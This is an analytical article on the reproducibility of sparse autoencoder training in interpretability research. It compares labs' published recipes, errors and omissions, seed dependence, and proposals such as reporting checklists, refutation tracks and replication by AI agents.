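A library's default can also perpetuate a questionable setting. In SAELens, BatchTopK SAEs have an L0 of 100 by default. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most published SAEs have too low an L0, and in the layers they tested in two small language models, the best results came at around 200. When too few features can fire, an SAE can reduce its error by blending concepts that tend to occur together. In the toy model with 11 active features, they limited an SAE to 5. The trained SAE blended features and had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct features had an error of 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction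 error would have favored the wrong SAE. Chanin helps maintain SAELens, and its default is still 100, though 200 may not suit other models or SAE sizes.

Bugs spread in the same way. In September 2025, SAELens (2025) fixed a bug in how it converted older TopK SAEs when loading them. Anyone who had used the faulty conversion would have been studying a different SAE from the original, even if the paper had described the original perfectly.

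The developers of SAELens warn that its defaults may not be optimal and suggest copying the configuration file of an SAE that somebody else has trained. This gives newcomers a complete list of settings, which many articles don't, but no reasons for any of them. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, the guide to another library, has better advice on starting weights. It recommends an automatic search for the scale that gives the lowest initial error on the user's own data. A user who does this doesn't need either version of Anthropic's range.

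### Two examples from 2026

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 544 SAEs, covering every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, and lists their sizes and L0, but others can't repeat the training from the release. Alibaba trained the SAEs on private data, according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which used a public dataset for its own Qwen SAEs so that others could repeat the work.

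*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out another gap. The Qwen-Scope team removed unusually large activations from its data but didn't specify the cut-off. The cut-off could matter a great deal. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire found that activations at the start of a text were 55 times as long as ordinary ones in an older Qwen model. The loss squares the error, so failing to reconstruct one of these activations is penalised as heavily as failing on about 3,000 ordinary ones.

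That article, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, also includes a later version of Anthropic's recipe. It describes one of its designs as "JumpReLU in the Anthropic form", trained with SAELens. The table compares this version with the original, the example in the SAELens guide and Gemma Scope 2.

| Setting | Anthropic, January 2025 | SAELens example | chanind-goodfire | McDougall and colleagues |
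|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of activations | √n | √n | √n | About 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | tanh | tanh | tanh | Squared distance from a target L0 |
| Penalty strength | "Around 10", or 20 | 5 | 0.625 | Not stated |
| Window | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.001 |
| Starting threshold | 0.1, or 1.105 if read literally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Strength of pre-act loss | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | None mentioned |
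| Learning rate | 0.0002 | Not set | 0.0003 | 0.00007 |
| Batch size | 32,768 | Not set | 4,096 | 4,096 |

SAELens keeps four of Anthropic's numbers unchanged, although the threshold is ambiguous. Its example has no setting for the encoder offsets that Anthropic considered important, and the library takes its starting decoder weights from the April 2024 recipe. The mistake that Anthropic corrected therefore never affected SAELens users, but they also aren't using the full January recipe.

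This is also weaker evidence of wide uptake than it looks. The account name "chanind" matches that of the account hosting the code for *Sparse but Wrong*, so the paper, the LessWrong post and the Goodfire article probably all involve the same person. Other SAELens users may have adopted the method without writing about it.

Even the same code and settings didn't guarantee the same SAE. The Goodfire article compares JumpReLU runs that differ only in how they stored Adam's running averages. The target L0, or number of active features, was 100. The runs reached 17 with full precision, 70 with 8-bit storage, and 86 with 8-bit storage and a different rounding method. The difference didn't show in the training loss.

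The article traces the problem to the thresholds, whose updates were about 13 times smaller with 8-bit storage. In a shorter test, L0 was 20 at full precision and 331 with 8-bit storage. Storing only the thresholds' averages at full precision reduced L0 to 27. This explanation rests on a single seed, but it gives anyone training a JumpReLU SAE with limited memory another setting to record.

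## Whether papers and peer review do better

Referees can ask for a missing setting before a paper is published, whereas readers of a lab note can only ask afterwards. Two papers from 2024 show how much difference this makes. OpenAI released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* as a preprint in June 2024 and published it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes Google DeepMind's design. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues released it as a preprint in April 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year.

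### What the two papers record

Both designs avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. OpenAI's TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. DeepMind's gated SAE splits the encoder into a part that determines which features fire and a part that determines how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first.

| Part of the record | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
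|---|---|---|
| Data | Passage length and scaling; no name for the training text | Passage lengths and shuffling; no name for the training text |
| Starting values | All given | Not stated |
| Optimiser | Adam with $\beta_1$ at 0.9; batches of 131,072 | Adam with $\beta_1$ at 0; batches of 4,096 |
| Learning rate | Constant; chosen from a trend in smaller runs | 0.0003 for gated SAEs, up to 0.001 for others; warm-up |
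| Dead features | An extra loss, with its settings | Resampling, "mostly" as in Anthropic's 2023 article |
| Ablation studies | Starting weights, dead-feature methods, encoder offset, decoder length | Three parts of the gated design |
| Code | Code and trained SAEs for GPT-2 | Pseudo-code |

OpenAI's paper comes closest to what critics of blog-first publishing want. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in its tests. The researchers attributed most of the improvement to the extra loss for dead features and to starting each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. Anthropic had included a similar starting rule in its April 2024 recipe without testing it separately. OpenAI also found that two parts of its own recipe hardly mattered, so a newcomer can safely start without them. Scaling the encoder's starting weights had no effect once they were parallel to the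 decoder directions, and removing the encoder's offset only slowed training slightly.

DeepMind's ablation study is narrower, testing only the new parts of the design on a one-layer model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that every key part was necessary for strong performance. This overstates their results, because removing one part, a scaling factor for each feature, lowered performance only slightly.

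A footnote in the same paper helps explain a puzzling result from 2023, when Conmy found that SAEs trained without shuffling did slightly better than those trained with it. He and his co-authors now report that shuffling was important on a larger model with passages of 2,048 tokens. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 tokens comes from about two passages, compared with 32 in Conmy's earlier runs. The footnote is a useful correction to a forum post, but readers of the post would have to find it in a paper about something else.

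### Errors that survived review

Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute to train than ordinary SAEs of the same size, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary ones 50% more features to make the comparison fair. The main text and the results tables agree on this, with 131,072 features for most gated SAEs and 196,608 for most ordinary ones. But the appendix on training swaps the two numbers. Someone who followed the appendix would give gated SAEs more features as well as more compute per feature, and would probably find a larger advantage for them than the paper reports.

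The paper also labels the same interval in its interpretability results a 90% confidence interval in the text and a 95% one in a figure caption. Four of the gated SAEs for Gemma-7B have a negative L0, as low as −851, which is impossible for an average number of active features. All four had weak penalties and so probably a great many active features, which suggests that a counter overflowed. The paper repeats Conmy's mistaken figure of 20 billion tokens for Anthropic's 2023 training run.

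These errors don't undermine the main result, and most are visible only because the paper includes detailed tables. But they are the same kind of mistake as those in Anthropic's January 2025 note, and neither the referees nor the eight authors caught them. An outside reader, Sam Marks, did find an error in a derivation in an earlier version, according to the acknowledgements. Referees mostly judge whether a paper's claims are new and well supported, and few have time to compare an appendix with the tables, as someone trying to run the recipe must.

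### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

For GPT-2, outsiders can download OpenAI's code and SAEs. For GPT-4, the same paper provides a browser for viewing an SAE's 16 million features, but not the SAE itself. It places the SAE five-sixths of the way through the model but does not give the number of layers or their width.

It also measures compute in a unit that only OpenAI can convert. One of its main results is that the best reconstruction error for a given budget is about

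$$0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the compute for training the SAE as a fraction of the compute for training GPT-4. Readers can work out that halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. They can't work out how many operations that is, because OpenAI has not disclosed the total for GPT-4.

The gaps in OpenAI's paper are strong evidence that secrecy matters more than format. Anthropic withheld similar details about Claude 3 Sonnet from a web article, and OpenAI withheld details about its commercial model despite peer review. Comparing the two models in OpenAI's paper is even more informative, because the authors, venue and referees were the same for both and only the commercial model has these gaps.

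OpenAI was candid about how well the SAE worked. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the SAE's loss recovered was a high 98.2%. A lab can evidently report an unflattering result about a secret model without revealing the model's size.

### What a "yes" means on the NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist of 15 questions, answering each with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. The question on reproducibility asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, to the extent that this affects its main claims. According to the guidelines, reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably.

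Rajamanoharan and colleagues answered "yes" to this question and to a separate one about training details, citing their explanation of the design, pseudo-code and appendix of settings. But the appendix doesn't say when resampling took place or name the training text, even though they attribute some strange results to a mismatch between that text and Gemma's training data. Anthropic's 2023 resampling schedule was for a run of a million steps, while DeepMind's runs had 300,000 or 400,000. Authors who answer "yes" state publicly that the record is sufficient, but the checklist doesn't require anyone to test this by training an SAE.

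DeepMind's authors answered "no" to the separate question about code. They said they were unable to release their code or activations, but that their pseudo-code and public libraries such as SAELens should be enough. The conference allows this, acknowledging in its guidelines that releasing code "might not be possible". Reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors must still offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which for a new algorithm can be a clear description. A rule requiring code would exclude much industrial research, and the conference evidently prefers an incomplete record to none. But descriptions of SAE training often leave out small choices that affect the result.

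The checklist did bring out one fact that informal accounts of SAE training rarely include. One of its questions is whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. DeepMind's researchers estimated that preliminary experiments took twice as much compute as the experiments in the paper, or about two-thirds of the total. This is the best public figure for how much searching goes into an SAE recipe. Newcomers can't learn from it which settings failed, so they may have to repeat some of the search.

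Papers from 2026 still vary in what they release. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes with code and trained SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, name their data, library and hardware, and promise to publish their code. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, link to their code and list the sizes of the nested groups in their Matryoshka SAEs, a setting DeepMind left out of its Gemma Scope 2 report.

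### Three labs and no agreed recipe

Stevens's guide shows what a practitioner can do with good papers. His two preferred references are OpenAI's paper and Gemma Scope, but he also takes advice from Anthropic's notes, such as capping the size of the gradient at 1. The three labs still leave him to choose several settings himself.

Stevens found no clear consensus on Adam's $\beta$ settings. Anthropic lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, OpenAI keeps it constant, and Google raises it gradually over the first 1,000 steps. Stevens raises it at the start and then lowers it for the rest of the run. He also describes a way to set the starting weights by blending randomly chosen data points with random noise. Anthropic suggested 80% data for SAEs but 40% for one kind of crosscoder, and Stevens concludes that no single blend suits everything.

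Some of these disagreements may not matter much. DeepMind found that setting $\beta_1$ to zero helped slightly, while OpenAI saw no major benefit from tuning it. OpenAI also tried several ways of lowering the learning rate and found that none consistently reduced training time. Published results like these show newcomers which choices are probably safe to ignore, which they couldn't learn from a list of each lab's final settings.

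### A web article becomes a preprint

Anthropic posted *Scaling Monosemanticity* to arXiv in May 2026. An earlier Thread article, *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had prompted much of the work on SAEs, had been there since 2022.

When Anthropic released the paper again as a preprint, it did not add the training recipe. Templeton and colleagues still send readers to the April 2024 note for the details. The preprint shows little sign of revision, since it keeps its 2024 date and its opening words, "Eight months ago".

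The full recipe therefore remains on a web page that Anthropic can change or remove. Some of the evidence is also still on the web, because readers of the preprint have to click on a feature's number to see a random sample of the texts that activate it. Posting the preprint may not have changed how researchers cite the work. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues listed both *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Towards Monosemanticity* as web pages.

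### Same recipe, different features

No methods section can remove the effect of the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this effect by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in that run.

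On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). Paulo and Belrose's lower figure of 30% came from a larger language model. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Independent groups would probably agree less than these runs did, because their data and its order would differ too.

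The type of SAE made a large difference. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older design, which Anthropic used in 2023, therefore gave the most repeatable features and the worst reconstruction. OpenAI documented TopK far better than Anthropic documented its 2023 recipe, but a reader who follows OpenAI's instructions exactly should expect less agreement between runs than with the older design.

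As a group, the unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise, but each SAE divides that region differently. Removing unstable features also damaged the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four unstable features were removed for every stable one.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a less reassuring result for the most important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the language model predicted text without them. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features failed to recur in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The two studies are compatible because this failure is mostly confined to the very top of the ranking. Across all features, importance and recurrence were weakly but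 positively related.

This happens because in many models most of the variation in activations lies along a single direction. Suppose that direction is $(1, 0)$ and the SAE has to reconstruct $(10, 0)$. One feature pointing along $(1, 0)$ can do it with an activation of 10. Two features pointing along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ can also do it, with activations of about 8.3 each, because their second components cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so if it allows both, it doesn't favour the first solution, and training with different seeds produces different combinations. Deleting one of the pair leaves $(5, 6.7)$ or $(5, -6.7)$, which is far from $(10, 0)$, so each feature looks very important. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, since its total activation is 10 instead of 16.7.

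Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. On GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised that share from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Some of the dependence on the seed therefore comes from a flaw in the training recipe, which better research can fix. But across all features, recurrence stayed between 44% and 68% even with the dominant direction removed.

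### Good scores from partly random features

A newcomer who can't match features one by one might check that a new SAE gets the same benchmark scores as the published one. Korznikov and colleagues show why this is weak evidence. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

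They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, and another froze the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

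The baselines are less random than these numbers suggest. The 0.73 for editing must come from the soft-frozen version, since SAEs with a completely frozen decoder scored only 0.57 to 0.62. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally perpendicular to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can learn a great deal. The completely frozen SAEs also reconstructed activations much worse, explaining 58% or 60% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% with full training.

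The result for detecting concepts is harder to dismiss. At one sparsity level, an SAE with a completely frozen decoder matched the fully trained one, with both scoring 0.70. The SAE has more than 73,000 features, so one will often track a given concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. So when someone repeats published work, matching the original score on some of the standard tests doesn't show that their SAE has learned good features.

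### Similar scores with less data

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even with less data. They counted a feature as shared only if it matched the same reference feature by both encoder weights and decoder direction, with a similarity above 0.7 on each.

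| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU | Shared features, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

These results, which are for Gemma-2-2B, suggest that a group with a small budget can match a published SAE's reconstruction while learning mostly different features. However, the main results don't include two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, so readers can't tell how high the percentages could go. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the runs did share starting weights, independent groups should expect less overlap than the table shows.

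The description of the training is also unclear in a way that affects the conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048, 500 million activations last for about 244,000 steps, but 5 million last for only about 2,400. These statements can't both be true, so the smallest SAEs may have differed because they were trained for fewer steps, not just on less data. Readers can find the conflict from the settings in the appendix and should be able to resolve it from the code.

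The choice of data also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations for variety instead of at random, automatic interpretability scores rose in 79% of comparisons, while reconstruction generally got worse. Both 2024 papers therefore leave a gap by not naming their training text.

### What to expect from a complete record

Someone with a complete recipe can repeat the training and should get similar reconstruction and sparsity. If the results differ a lot, they can rule out the documented settings one at a time. Without the recipe, they can't tell whether an unfamiliar set of features comes from a wrong setting, too little data or the random seed.

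The seed matters most for claims about one particular feature, which the original authors can check by retraining with other seeds. Five more runs would be informative, because a feature that recurs half the time has only a 3% chance of appearing in all five. Those runs would cost a few dollars at most for an SAE with 16,000 features on a small model, but each would be very expensive for an SAE the size of Anthropic's largest Sonnet SAE.

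## Proposals for keeping both speed and a complete record

Retraining an SAE with five more seeds is useful only if someone pays for the runs, writes up the results and makes sure readers of the original paper find out. Researchers get little credit for this work. Proposals for improving the record differ mainly in who would do it and what they would get in return.

### A shared site for replications and failures

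Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that much of what researchers know about published results never gets into a paper. Failed replications, small corrections and warnings about methods are scattered across forum comments, Discord servers, threads on X and private messages, where newcomers struggle to find them. One of their examples is a 2025 debate about SAEs trained on language models with random weights. Sam Marks pointed out on X that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". Bricken and colleagues had published a version in 2023, inside a very long article.

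Their main example is two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of how small neural networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the possible reorderings of five objects. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. This is good evidence that peer review doesn't keep the record consistent, but weaker evidence for a new platform, since an ordinary paper resolved the conflict.

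Lan and colleagues propose a website where anyone can post a partial result, a replication or an objection to a single plot, with code and data attached, and where others can respond at any time. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge with new evidence. Their sample guidelines include training several SAEs to see whether a feature recurs, and comparing features with those from a random model. The site would also track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of these failed, the site would mark the claim as doubtful and notify everyone following that claim.

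Ghost grads are a good test of this last idea. When Anthropic disclosed the bug in its code, a tracking system could have warned everyone relying on the January 2024 note, perhaps including the researchers who still cited it in late 2025. But someone would first have had to record the link between the note's advice and the experiments behind it. Lan and colleagues suggest having AI agents trace such links and people check them.

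Some researchers think it is too early for standards. Lan and colleagues answer that they want to start a process, not impose a complete set of rules, and that a fast-growing field will only get harder to organise. They address the fear that standards would stifle new work by proposing that guidelines cover only the minimum and that users remove any they can't justify. They also expect guidelines for general approaches to outlast particular techniques. The history of SAEs partly supports this expectation. A guideline on Adam's $\beta_1$ written in early 2024 would have gone out of date within weeks, but one telling authors to state whether they sum or average the squared errors would still be useful.

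The weakest part of the plan is participation. Lan and colleagues presented the platform only in July 2026, at a leading NLP conference, and they write that it depends on active users, "which we have not gathered yet". They hope to test the idea through surveys and workshops. They accept that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and hope that public portfolios of reviews, like profiles on the programming site Stack Overflow, would help. That might attract students looking for jobs. It is less clear why an established researcher with readers on LessWrong would move to a site that doesn't yet have active users.

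### Credit from conferences

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that machine-learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own peer review and the same prestige as the main track. The conference would link each critique to the paper it criticises, and the original authors would take part in the review. The largest conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper, so critics turn to social media or stay silent. One researcher found that the inventors of a new optimiser had compared it with a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter, believing that the field wouldn't value a publication about it.

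Schaeffer and colleagues chose "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a result can reproduce and still mislead people. The finding by Korznikov and colleagues that partly random SAEs score well on standard tests would fit their proposed track. Complaints about missing training settings would fit less well, because under the proposal, reviewers should reject submissions that only nitpick minor details, and a missing learning rate looks minor to anyone who isn't trying to train the SAE. The track would also focus on conference papers, so critiques of Anthropic's web articles might not qualify.

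Schaeffer and colleagues think better peer review is an unrealistic remedy, partly because NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025 and qualified reviewers are scarce. But their own track would also need careful reviewers, since critiques can be wrong too. They mention a refutation whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. They also released a sample critique for the track, which uses the original code to run new experiments on a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025.

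Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues set up a track at ICLR for peer-reviewed blog posts about earlier papers. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, they explain that they hoped these posts would document pitfalls and "tricks" that the original authors had not clearly communicated. A junior researcher could get credit for a single post without maintaining a blog or spending the hundred hours or more that Distill's guidelines mentioned.

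Conmy's ranking of SAE training tricks is much the sort of post the track was meant for, but he couldn't have submitted it under its rules. Posts had to discuss papers already published at ICLR, and *Towards Monosemanticity* was a web article. Authors also couldn't write about work from their own institution. This rule prevents self-promotion, but it also excludes the people who know which tricks they left out of their papers. The track can therefore publish tricks that outsiders have rediscovered, which helps later groups, but only after those outsiders have repeated the work.

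### Replication as a first research job

Second Look Research, which publishes open replications of AI safety research, assigns them to people early in their careers. Its 2026 summer fellows reproduced all three main claims of a study linking superposition to adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that fool a model). They worked in the study's toy setting and released their code. They also partly replicated an Anthropic study of alignment training. The fellows ran into incomplete or unreleased code and settings that differed from those in the papers, and they found that writing up a replication can take longer than the engineering.

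The organisation next planned to have a part-time undergraduate rerun some of these experiments whenever a major new model comes out, for up to about $5,000 per paper. It acknowledges that experienced researchers rarely want such work, which seldom leads to a full publication. A student gets training and a way into the field. This is the most convincing proposal so far for who would do the work, but it needs funding and mentors, and a small team can cover only a few papers.

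### A minimum reporting list

Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. In 2001, biologists proposed MIAME ("minimum information about a microarray experiment"), a list of what researchers must report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare their results. Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for effective standards, but they cite only the original proposal, which was published too early to show whether biologists complied.

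Asking for information on a form doesn't guarantee an answer that others can use. The NeurIPS checklist for authors includes compute, but *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) could take the compute for a chosen experiment directly from the paper in only 20 of 100 cases from the 2025 conference. Some of the other papers may have reported a total for several experiments.

A list for SAE training could be short. Each row below would have closed a gap that slowed someone down or left a result unclear.

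| What to report | A gap it would have closed |
|---|---|
| Model, layer and training text; passage length; scaling, centring and removal of activations | Unnamed training text in both 2024 papers; Qwen-Scope's missing cut-off |
| Encoder and loss formulas exactly as the code computes them | Sum or mean of the squared errors in 2023; the misprinted pre-act loss in 2025 |
| Starting values, optimiser settings, schedules, number of steps and numerical precision | Anthropic's missing learning rate in 2023 |
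| Treatment of dead features, with its timing | DeepMind's unstated resampling schedule |
| L0, loss recovered and dead features, with definitions, for at least three seeds | No count of dead features in Anthropic's April 2024 results |
| Settings that failed, and comparisons already made | The resampling comparison that Conmy had to repeat |
| Code version, configuration file and dated corrections | Changed defaults in SAELens; Anthropic's undated correction |

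The team that trained the SAE would have to fill in the list, but most of the entries are already in its configuration file, and a library could export them automatically. Running extra seeds takes more compute, so a lab with a very large SAE might reasonably report one run and say so. For a commercial model, the lab could write "withheld" where necessary, so readers would know the omission was deliberate. Neuronpedia and similar sites could ask for the list before accepting an upload, which would encourage authors to complete it. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and even a complete list would not show that any feature is meaningful.

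### Replication by AI agents

AI agents don't need prestige or a career, so they could take on much of this work if they are good enough at it. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance and gave the agent the paper, whatever its authors had released and limited computing time. To succeed, the agent had to run the experiment itself and get a result within a set tolerance of the published number.

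| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Share of conference papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the code | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 44% | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 13% | 15% |

The shares come from a larger sample of 687 papers. The other 10% had no experiments or relied on material that outsiders couldn't get. Salunkhe and colleagues would therefore have excluded a paper about an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

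The success rates suggest that having code helps agents a great deal, though the papers without code may be harder for other reasons. None of the four agents used a leading model, and each had one attempt per paper, so the best current models would probably do better. For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. They also note that recent models have largely solved an older benchmark that includes only papers whose code is known to work.

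Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, so the agents rarely failed for lack of it. Their most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Authors can make such checks easier by publishing intermediate results, such as the share of dead features partway through training, but the agent still has to look at them.

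Replication went better for a 2026 Anthropic study of what the company calls a global workspace in Claude. Anthropic published open code for the main methods and invited Nanda to review the study. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports that a coding agent given the paper replicated its method "pretty well" on an open model. The method estimates which words an internal activation makes the model more likely to say later. It has fewer settings than an SAE, so this was an easier test than replicating SAE training.

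Nanda credits the paper's detailed appendices with helping his team replicate the work. One of them included tests for checking the replication. Anthropic had also published ablations showing that 10 prompts worked almost as well as the 1,000 it had used. Nanda's team used 25, which cut the main computation by a factor of 40. The 2023 SAE recipe included no such shortcut. Two of the experiments, on poetry and arithmetic, failed to replicate. Nanda thinks his team may have made a mistake or the open model may have been too weak, and he recommends carefully checking anything an agent builds.

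Agents can also review research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system that examines the code and data behind interpretability papers as well as the text. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Agents seem less reliable at establishing what a feature does. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), ten agent set-ups came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart with SAE features, but fell well short at using features to steer a model's behaviour. The organisers of a 2026 reproduction challenge at ICML told their AI judge not to trust the agents' assessments of their own work, and they rechecked every claim that a paper had been refuted.

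### Cheap tuning and written recipes

Agents can also take over the tuning. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes giving Claude artificial activations with about 16,000 known features. The SAE's F1 score measures how accurately its features fire when the true ones are present. Overnight, Claude raised this score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, the score reached 0.97.

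This task was unusually well suited to an agent because Claude could score every attempt against the true features and each SAE took about 20 minutes to train. Chanin has not been able to confirm the gains on real language models, where the benchmarks are noisy and a proper test of one change can easily cost over $1,000. Claude also made mistakes that would damage a shared record. In one case, a bug kept an experiment from testing an idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work.

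Claude also depended on what other people had written down. Of the five changes that helped, two were already options in Chanin's code, one was Chanin's idea, and Claude adapted the other two from published papers. One of those papers was from 2010, and Chanin had never heard of its algorithm. A commenter replied that such algorithms were "definitely in the water supply in 2024" among people working on SAEs. An agent can find an old paper in minutes, but it has no access to tips that researchers exchanged only in private.

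Cheap tuning therefore weakens the complaint about wasted human hours, at least for small models and clear goals, but it makes complete recipes more valuable. Suppose an agent plans to test 20 changes on a language model at $1,000 each, and a published list of failures rules out eight of them. Every group that uses the list saves $8,000. Running fewer tests also reduces the risk of being misled by a lucky result. If none of the changes helps and each has a 5% chance of appearing to, testing 12 instead of 20 lowers the chance of at least one false success from 64% to 46%.
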